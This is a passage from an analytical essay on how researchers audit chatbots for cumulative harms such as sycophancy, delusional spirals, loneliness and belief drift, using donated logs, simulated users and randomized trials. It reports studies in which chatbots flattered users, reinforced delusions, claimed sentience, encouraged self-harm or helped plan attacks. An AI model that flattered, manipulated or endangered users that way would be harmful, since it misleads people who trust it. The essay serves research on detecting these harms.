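Checking flagged conversations again helps more. If a second detector were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the conversations that both flagged would contain the pattern. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, such as reading fiction as a confession. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read all of them agreed with only 82.

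The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used must be far more specific than the one in this calculation. It rated only 0.076% of conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, so its false alarms can't have exceeded that share. But we can't tell how many of those ratings were right. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success. The researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

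How much false alarms matter depends on how the provider uses the detector. Alerting a relative or the police would be indefensible when ten out of eleven alarms are false. Using the same detector to compare two versions of a chatbot could be reasonable if it makes mistakes equally often with both.

### Histories that users donate

Users can supply records of their own conversations over months or years, which the Claude.ai study lacked. Volunteers usually export their chat history and upload it to a research site, often with a short survey about themselves. The researchers then remove names and other identifying details. The provider doesn't have to approve the research, because ChatGPT has an export feature and EU law entitles people to a copy of their personal data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect 138,231 conversations from 300 people who had each used ChatGPT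 for at least 90 days. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on a collection of 202,590 conversations, some from as early as December 2022, from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

Donated histories can also show what a chatbot stored about its user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 65 of 80 participants had conversations in which ChatGPT saved or changed a memory. An investigator could compare answers before and after such a change to see whether the lean grew.

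Most people don't donate their chats, and those who do differ from those who don't. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people (about 27%) completed the study and gave their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of Character.AI, a companion service, who donated their chats with those who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers corrected for this by modeling who is likely to donate, but the correction is limited by what they knew about the people who refused. Someone who is ashamed of what they told a chatbot, or no longer trusts researchers because of it, may never appear in such a study.

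*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* instead sought out people who had been harmed. Its 19 participants came through a survey and through the Human Line Project, which supports people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers read samples of the participants' chat logs, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had a language model apply the codes to all 391,562 messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

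Those last replies were harmful by themselves. The logs also contain many replies that would pass any output review, such as summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Participants had about 250 conversations each on average, with a median length of 14 messages. An auditor who read one conversation at random would usually see only a tiny part of what had happened to the person.

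Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This might mean that affection keeps people talking, or that people who are already absorbed become affectionate. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we don't know how often the same chatbot behaviour occurs with people who come to no harm. Applying the 28 codes to the chat histories of ordinary donors would help answer that. It would also test the codes, since the model and the human readers agreed only moderately overall and hardly at all on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

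Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied who was leading whom in chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. Their model allows each side's messages to influence the other's, with effects that build up and fade over time. It fitted the logs much better than a model in which the human was the main driver. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's earlier statements on its later ones. Something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could produce some of these patterns. But if the chatbot's earlier statements matter that much, starting a fresh conversation might interrupt a spiral even when the user's beliefs haven't changed.

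### Simulated users in long conversations

Researchers who have no logs can write the user's side of the conversation themselves, most simply as a script prepared in advance. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases of harm, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which made 2,160 scenarios. For each scenario, it also wrote a series of user messages that grew more disturbed, following clinical models of how the condition develops. The researchers sent these messages to four chatbots, and another model judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

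The four chatbots produced 157,054 replies. Outside the opening small talk, the grader judged that 37% of replies made matters worse and 53% made them better. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 87% of the time on average, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. All four chatbots did relatively badly in the first stage, when the signs of distress were still faint. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% in that stage to 93% in the fourth.

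The 37% doesn't estimate how often chatbots harm people, because the scripted user gets worse whatever the chatbot replies. The grader also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, to keep its judgments independent. The study therefore applies output review to long conversations. This method can detect replies that are badly suited to a crisis, but not a slight lean across many replies.

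In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play the user in 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, responding to what the chatbot wrote over 20 turns. Half the conversations went through the ChatGPT website, with research assistants pasting each message by hand, and half through the programming interface, which most researchers use because it is easy to automate. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface as on the website, while GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. Even a careful audit through the programming interface can therefore misrepresent how the chatbot behaves for most people, who use the website.

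On the website, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start and less as the conversation went on, whereas GPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end. A total would hide this difference, which matters because a referral is probably worth more once the user is in trouble. Results also went out of date quickly. An earlier test of GPT-5, run through the programming interface in August 2025, found roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated it in October, under the same model name, the proportions were reversed.

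One objection to these tests is that a simulated user cannot be harmed and may not behave like a real person. In one of these conversations, the simulated user kept chatting while it reported being in an ambulance and then at the hospital. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. The best reply is that the tests measure the chatbot's behaviour, and a chatbot that tells a simulated user to stop taking a medicine will probably tell some real users the same. This reply works for a single bad answer but is weaker for cumulative harm, which depends on how the person reacts to each answer and what they ask next.

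*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) partly overcomes this by replaying real people's messages. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, gave newer models the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and graded the reply. With about 20 messages of history, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant cases. Adding the 350 messages that came before raised the figure to 41.1%. This is some of the best evidence that a long history can change what a chatbot does, because the user's message is the same in both conditions.

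All the models the researchers tested did better than the original chatbots on most measures, but this comparison overstates the improvement. The researchers had chosen stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model was likely to do better on a second attempt. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% with 50.3%. The real user never saw the new replies, so we can't tell from this test whether a better answer early on would have changed the rest of the conversation.

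### From YouTube's recommendations to chatbots

Researchers faced a similar problem when critics accused YouTube of radicalizing its viewers. Early audits, such as *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), examined what the site recommended. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) report in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that audits in which bots blindly followed the recommendations found ideological bias, while studies of real viewers found no average increase in radical viewing over time. Neither method could settle whether the recommendations radicalized viewers, because the bots didn't behave like real people and viewing histories don't show what people would have watched without the recommendations.

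Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined real viewing histories with automated accounts. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 people, giving extra weight to heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history, while the other three chose from the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion. The difference between the first account and the other three measured what the person's own choices added to what the recommender offered.

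On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although they lingered on the homepage. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pulling typical viewers towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. We can learn little from it about the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The method also assumes that each person's viewing history reflects their own preferences, even though earlier recommendations may have helped to shape that history.

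An auditor could adapt this design to chatbots by giving two accounts the same donated history, switching memory off in one, and asking both the same new questions. Any consistent difference between the answers would come from what the chatbot had stored. The auditor wouldn't need the provider's cooperation, although the provider's terms may forbid automated accounts and it may block those it detects. Running many such accounts is getting easier, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) relies on AI agents to run them.

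Published audits of radicalization by chatbots have so far been simpler. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers wrote prompts imitating users who were encountering, adopting or preparing to act on antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas, and rated about 1,800 responses for risk on a scale from one to five. Arya, the chatbot of the fringe platform Gab, gave high-risk responses to 162 of 180 prompts. Among mainstream chatbots, about 1 response in 30 was high-risk.

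The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. More extreme prompts may not explain the rise, since scores were similar whether the imagined user was just curious or close to acting. A firmer test would be to give a chatbot the last prompt without the earlier conversation and see whether the score fell. Dukić and colleagues describe the harms as often cumulative, but they rated what the chatbots wrote and did not measure anyone's beliefs.

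*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* recounts two examples that show the difference between a harmful answer and a harmful pattern. Arya told a user who was worried about crime by migrants, "Arm your household now." Any competent review would reject that answer. Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually conceded points in a conversation about the harm feminism supposedly does to men, and after ten exchanges it said, "I will no longer defend feminism." A reviewer who saw only that sentence might well pass it, because a chatbot has no duty to defend feminism. The full conversation shows that the user had worn the chatbot down, which should worry an auditor.

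Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes an investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help plan an attack. This is a serious but ordinary failure, the kind that output review exists to catch. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) studies gradual influence by having one copy of a small language model try to change the beliefs of another copy that plays a person. Its results describe how a model imitates being persuaded, which may have little to do with how people are persuaded.

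### What users notice for themselves

Users can also report harm directly, and researchers can read public posts without anyone's permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, collected 35,390 screenshots that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. They found six kinds of harmful behaviour, of which harassment and violence was the most frequent. An auditor writing test prompts might never have thought of some of the others, such as a companion claiming to have been unfaithful. But people post what shocks or amuses them, usually a few lines at a time, so their screenshots are unlikely to capture a year of mild agreement.

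*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that users should have a larger and more continuous role in auditing. Auditors usually test a chatbot without memory and decide beforehand what counts as harm. But a personalized chatbot behaves differently with each user, and two people of the same background can reasonably disagree about whether an answer was hurtful. The same person may also change their mind later. Cha therefore wants users to be able to describe and contest harm as they use the chatbot, but warns that this could leave minority users doing most of the unpaid work and giving up the most privacy.

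Cha's argument concerns harms that people can recognize, but people often don't recognize belief drift. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Most still held those beliefs and some thanked the chatbot, so a complaints button would not have revealed the harm.

### Whether looking is itself intrusive

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and someone who reads a year of one user's conversations may learn more about that user than their closest friends know. It is therefore reasonable to object that searching conversations for subtle harm would itself invade users' privacy. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which collected students' ChatGPT histories, frames this objection in terms of "contextual integrity", the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. Moving a private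 chat into a research database breaks those norms unless the user agrees, and even then, the people mentioned in the chat have not agreed.

Researchers have several replies to privacy concerns. Donors consent and can withdraw. The students' histories came without demographic details, so that nobody could link a conversation to a student. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, used histories from the four-country collection in which generic labels had replaced names and places. Providers already store the conversations, and a system like Anthropic's lets researchers study summaries without reading the originals.

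These protections make cumulative harm harder to audit, because auditors often need the same details that identify a person. Without demographic information, nobody can tell whether the harm falls on isolated or elderly users. Moore and colleagues couldn't reliably remove identifying details from their longer histories, so they published only the short ones. Sharma and colleagues protected users by examining one conversation at a time, which meant they couldn't see patterns across many conversations.

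To detect a lean like the invented assistant's, a provider could avoid much of this conflict by having software count how often the answers sided with each user, discard the text, and report only how the counts were distributed across all users. The auditor would learn whether a few people were receiving far more agreement than the rest, but not who they were or what they had asked. Outsiders would have to trust the provider's counting, but they could check some of it by running test accounts and comparing their own counts with the provider's.

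## Testing whether the patterns change people

An investigator who has found the lean in the invented assistant's answers still doesn't know whether it makes anyone stop taking their medicine. To find out, the investigator has to show general causation, which means that an exposure can cause a kind of harm in a population. The most direct way is an experiment that randomly assigns some users to the leaning assistant and others to an impartial one. With enough users, the two groups start out similar in age, health, loneliness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If more people in the first group then stop taking their medicine, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the lean caused it.

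### Why heavy users might do worse anyway

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots the most are also the loneliest. This association could appear even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 20% of people are already lonely, and 40% of lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else. A third of heavy users will then be lonely, compared with only 16% of light users, even if using the chatbot doesn't change how lonely anyone is.

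Studies that follow the same people over time can still leave it unclear whether chatbot use changes them. 404 Media describes a study that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked higher chatbot use with greater loneliness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using the companions more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for people's initial well-being and their later use. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, it can't show whether chatbot use led people to withdraw or whether they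 used chatbots because they were already isolated.

The same problem can arise in a randomized trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In their updated report, the researchers found no significant effect of these assignments, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes. Because the researchers didn't randomize the amount of use, this second finding is an association, like those in the surveys.

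The first finding is evidence about whether the voice and the topic matter. It doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, because everyone in the trial used one. With about 330 people in each voice or text condition, the trial could also have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

### Changing how much people use a chatbot

For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly chose half of a large sample of French adults and asked them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the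 AI group found the conversations pleasant.

The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), gave reasons to expect either result. Daily conversations might help people make sense of their troubles or lead them to dwell on those troubles. The conversations might also give people the confidence to see friends, or take the place of seeing friends.

This is good evidence that asking people to confide in an AI every day can make them lonelier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's answers. The control group had no daily task, and writing about their problems for a month might make some people feel worse no matter who replies. The researchers did not see the conversations, so they can't say whether sycophancy contributed. A trial this large can also detect effects too small for most participants to notice.

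A control group with its own daily task deals with the first of these problems. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot may have been ineffective against loneliness but not harmful.

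Researchers can also test a chatbot's effects by taking it away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users for people who spent at least 15 minutes a day with it, then randomly assigned them to keep or lose access. A browser extension blocked AI assistants and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations for lapses. The study found that those who stopped became less lonely and interacted more with other people.

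This design is better for studying dependence than asking new users to start, because it tests people who already have the habit. The extension also recorded the date on which each person first broke the rule, which gives a rough measure of who finds it hard to stop. But taking away an assistant removes flattery, late-night use and help with spreadsheets all at once, so a provider can't learn from the result which of them to change.

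Some experiments have found benefits. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested chatbots with different instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly and empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. Loneliness also fell when people talked with a chatbot every day for a week.

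These results are compatible with the French ones. Someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be eating dinner alone more often by the end of the month. A provider that measured only the first outcome would conclude that its product worked, and a critic who measured only the second would miss why people valued it. For someone who is housebound and has nobody to eat with, the relief may well matter more. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness declined. The decline is hard to interpret without a control group, because people who join a programme when they feel especially lonely will often feel better later anyway.

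### Changing how the chatbot answers

To test how a pattern in AI answers changes people, an experiment has to vary the answers and keep the amount of use the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for single conversations in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

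They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. This is the "dependence" in the title, but wanting to return to a chatbot is very different from being unable to cut down. The study shows that one clearly sycophantic conversation can produce these effects, but not whether thousands of acceptable answers can.

The results also depend on what sycophantic replies are compared with. In the two experiments with written scenarios, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with online readers that the person was in the wrong, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single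 sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The neutral version is the better comparison for the invented assistant, since an assistant that argues with its users has its own bias.

In their main trial, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake, so flattery probably had larger effects than it would in ordinary use.

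Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one narrowed by 0.37 points, on a seven-point scale, the gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. Their satisfaction with their real social lives, which the researchers had registered as an exploratory outcome, was also lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants saw other people just as much, and three of the trial's four main outcomes did not change significantly: intellectual humility, how well participants felt other people understood them, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

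### Whether the effect builds up and lasts

A test at the end of three weeks can't show whether an effect grew or appeared on the first day and stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about advice every week and found that the shift towards the AI emerged early and persisted. Of the measures they took after each conversation, only participants' feeling that the AI understood them increased over time, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions.

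*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments designed to answer this question. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was, meaning how much it joked, disclosed things about itself and showed an interest in the person. They did this by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity and adjusting its strength. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

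Relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same month, people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose it. Their sadness averaged about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. None of this had a detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. If memory carries a bias from one conversation to the next, as tests of chatbots suggest, its effect on people may take more than four weeks to appear.

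The effects on engagement and attachment were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, so an auditor who compared only the warmest and coldest versions would underestimate these effects. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once and answered questions a month later. Four weeks of conversations with relationship-seeking AI had raised belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, although most people still didn't believe it. In the single-conversation study, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. This comes close to showing that many conversations can change a belief that one conversation does not. The main weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study. A stronger version would randomize the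 number of conversations and test whether the two effects differed, since one significant result and one insignificant result do not establish that they did.

Few people have much invested in whether machines are conscious, so political convictions may be harder to change. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. Belief drift requires a lasting change, so researchers would need to question people again some weeks after they stopped using the chatbot. If their views had returned to where they started, the chatbot would have affected little beyond what they said that day. The same follow-up is useful for studying dependence, because some people may miss a chatbot for a week and then forget about it, while others look for a replacement.

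### How many people a trial needs

A trial can easily be too small to find a real effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power), and use a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't, counting errors in both directions. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two averages, each group then needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / *d*²

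people. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In the invented example, the lean raises average conviction by 0.1 standard deviations over a year, so *n* is about 1,570.

That would establish that the lean changes beliefs, but not that it makes more people stop taking their medicine. Among 1,570 people, about two would stop with an impartial assistant and three with the leaning one. To detect a rise from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂, each group needs about

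*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. For the rise from 0.135% to 0.187%, this comes to about 95,000. There would then be about 128 cases in one group and 177 in the other. The French trial would have needed about fifteen times as many participants.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What the trial has to detect | People needed in each group |
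|---|---|
| An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations after a year | 1,570 |
| The same shift, if only half of the leaning group uses the assistant | 6,280 |
| The first four weeks of that shift, if it grows steadily | 265,000 |
| Severe cases rising from 0.135% to 0.187%, because everyone shifts slightly | 95,000 |
| Severe cases rising from 0.135% to 0.92%, because a typical 5% shift a lot | 1,330 |
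| A doubling of violent attacks from one per million people | 23.5 million |

The third row is the biggest problem for existing research. In four weeks, a steady drift produces only a thirteenth of its yearly effect. The number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so a month-long trial needs 169 times as many people as a year-long one. Trials of three or four weeks with a few hundred people in each group could hardly have detected a drift as slow as the invented one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. A trial that splits that many people into two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A finding of "no significant effect" from such a trial rules out large effects but provides little evidence about small ones.

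Measuring everyone's conviction at the start reduces the number of people a trial needs, because researchers can allow for how convinced each person already was. If conviction at the start correlates at 0.7 with conviction at the end, the 1,570 people needed falls to about 800. This helps much less with the rare cases. For attacks, no trial is realistic, so an investigator can only test for a change in attitudes.

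### How a trial can mislead

Dropouts can hide a harm even when very few of them leave because of it. In the trial with 95,000 people per group, the leaning assistant produces 49 extra cases. The effect would disappear if 49 of the people in its group who stopped taking their medicine, or about one in 1,900 of the group, also stopped answering surveys. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their original participants. Kirk and colleagues lost 11%, which is low for a month of daily conversations but still far more than it would take to hide a rare harm.

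Comparing dropout rates between groups is a useful check. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of people in the AI groups did not complete all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the three versions. In the group without AI, 10% dropped out, but those people had only two surveys to complete. Comparisons between the versions are therefore safer than comparisons with no AI. The French plan included Lee bounds, which estimate how large or small the effect could be if the extra people who left one group had all been at one extreme. This method works well for averages but is little use for rare harms, because an extra 1% loss from a group of 95,000 is 950 people, over five times the number of severe cases.

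An average can also hide a susceptible group, but comparing the spread of convictions would help reveal one. The spread stays the same if everyone shifts by the same amount, but it grows by about 9% if only 5% of people, otherwise typical, shift by 2 standard deviations. A trial with 1,570 people per group would usually detect that increase, using data the researchers already have.

Finding out who is susceptible is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found none. That is weak evidence that such people are safe, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Testing many subgroups can also produce false positives. If the assistant affects nobody and researchers test twenty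 independent subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant effect. Li and colleagues warn that subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings, partly for this reason. Researchers usually guard against this by naming the subgroups in advance, as the French researchers did with age, sex, relationship status, remote working and initial loneliness.

Kirk and colleagues instead sorted people by how their own ratings changed. In their study, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. That figure means little by itself, because ratings change for many reasons and random changes alone would put some people in every category. Comparing the randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. The evidence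 for this was modest, since the researchers tested only for an increase and got a *p*-value of 0.025. The evidence was stronger for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, among whom one more person in every 11 showed the pattern.

All of these calculations assume that one person's assistant doesn't affect anyone else. But a user who comes to distrust a medicine may tell a sister in the control group, who then stops taking it too. That would make the two groups more alike, so the trial would underestimate the harm. An assistant can also affect people outside the trial. When Cheng and colleagues' participants became less willing to apologize, this hurt the people waiting for an apology. Researchers could measure some of these effects, which Ifländer and colleagues count as harms, by also surveying participants' partners and friends.

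Researchers can measure effects that spread between people by randomizing whole towns instead of individuals. This requires a larger sample because people in the same town resemble one another, so each additional person provides less new information. If each town has 1,000 users and 1% of the variation in conviction is between towns, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Detecting the average shift would then take around 17,300 people in each group.

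### Who could run the trial

Outside researchers can run the smaller trials. Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions to make the same model sycophantic or neutral, without the provider's help, and Kirk and colleagues could alter an open model directly. Kirk's team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, and a government body or a large university could probably afford a year-long trial with a few thousand volunteers. A trial with 190,000 people would be much harder to afford. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus to each person who finished, which would come to $1.9 million for a trial that size, before paying anyone for a year of conversations. Volunteers talking to a researcher's chatbot about assigned topics may also behave differently from people using their own assistant at home.

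A provider can randomize its existing users by changing a setting. Software companies often test changes this way, and some keep a small random group of users, called a holdout, on an older version for months after everyone else has switched. If the invented provider gave one user in a thousand an impartial assistant for a year, the holdout would contain 100,000 people, enough to detect the rise in severe cases if the company could find out who had stopped taking their medicine.

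The provider could identify some of these people from their conversations, but not reliably, and an assistant that leans one way might change what users mention as well as what they do. Surveys are more direct, but if only one user in ten answers, the provider needs to invite about 950,000 people in each group. Linking accounts to pharmacy records would be more accurate, but users would have to consent to their chatbot company learning what they have been prescribed. An independent researcher could instead link the records and give the provider only the totals.

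Keeping a holdout group on an old version measures the combined effect of every change made since. If the new version is both more flattering and better at medical questions, the two effects may cancel out, and the provider could wrongly conclude that flattery does no harm. The provider would learn more by withholding from the holdout group only the change it was worried about. It would still have to send urgent safety fixes to both groups.

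The ethical objection to experimenting on people with an assistant that could harm them is strong when a randomly chosen group gets a more sycophantic version than everyone else has. It is much weaker when that group gets the impartial version and everyone else keeps the product they were already using, although users should still know about the study and be able to leave it. If early results showed that the impartial group was doing better, the provider would have to decide how soon to give that version to everyone.

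The greater difficulty may be that a provider has little reason to look for such a result, and less reason to publish it. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing the outcomes, subgroups and length of the trial before it starts, and by analysing the data independently. The auditor would also need to see the results of every trial, including those that found nothing, because a company that ran twenty trials and published only the most favourable could make almost any assistant look safe.

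## Who is morally responsible for a harm made of harmless acts

Suppose a trial shows that the invented assistant's lean made about 52,000 people stop taking a medicine they needed. The provider could still reply that every answer was acceptable and that no single answer made a difference. Philosophers have argued about this type of defence for half a century, mostly in discussing polluters, voters and shoppers. Whether it works for a chatbot depends on how many separate agents contributed to the harm, what they could have known, and what the users chose.

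### Torturers and bandits

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two ways of causing the same pain. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain, and his torturer turns the switch on his machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

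Hardly anyone believes that the new method is morally acceptable, and Parfit offered a principle to explain why it isn't. An act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The principle also covers two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Both act wrongly, even though he would still have died if only one of them had fired.

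Jonathan Glover had reached a similar view in 1975 with a different argument. In his example, described in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people have 100 beans each for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's whole plateful. On the second, each takes one bean from every plate, which still adds up to 100 beans. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's remark that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody notices the loss of one bean. But the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, we should count each act as a hundredth of that harm instead of as nothing.

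However, dividing a result into equal shares can lead people to make the wrong choice. In one of Parfit's examples, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each person's equal share is 20 lives. By that count, the fifth person should join them rather than go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, even though the four can save the miners without help and the ten would die. Equal shares are a safe guide only when each act adds the same amount, as each stolen bean does.

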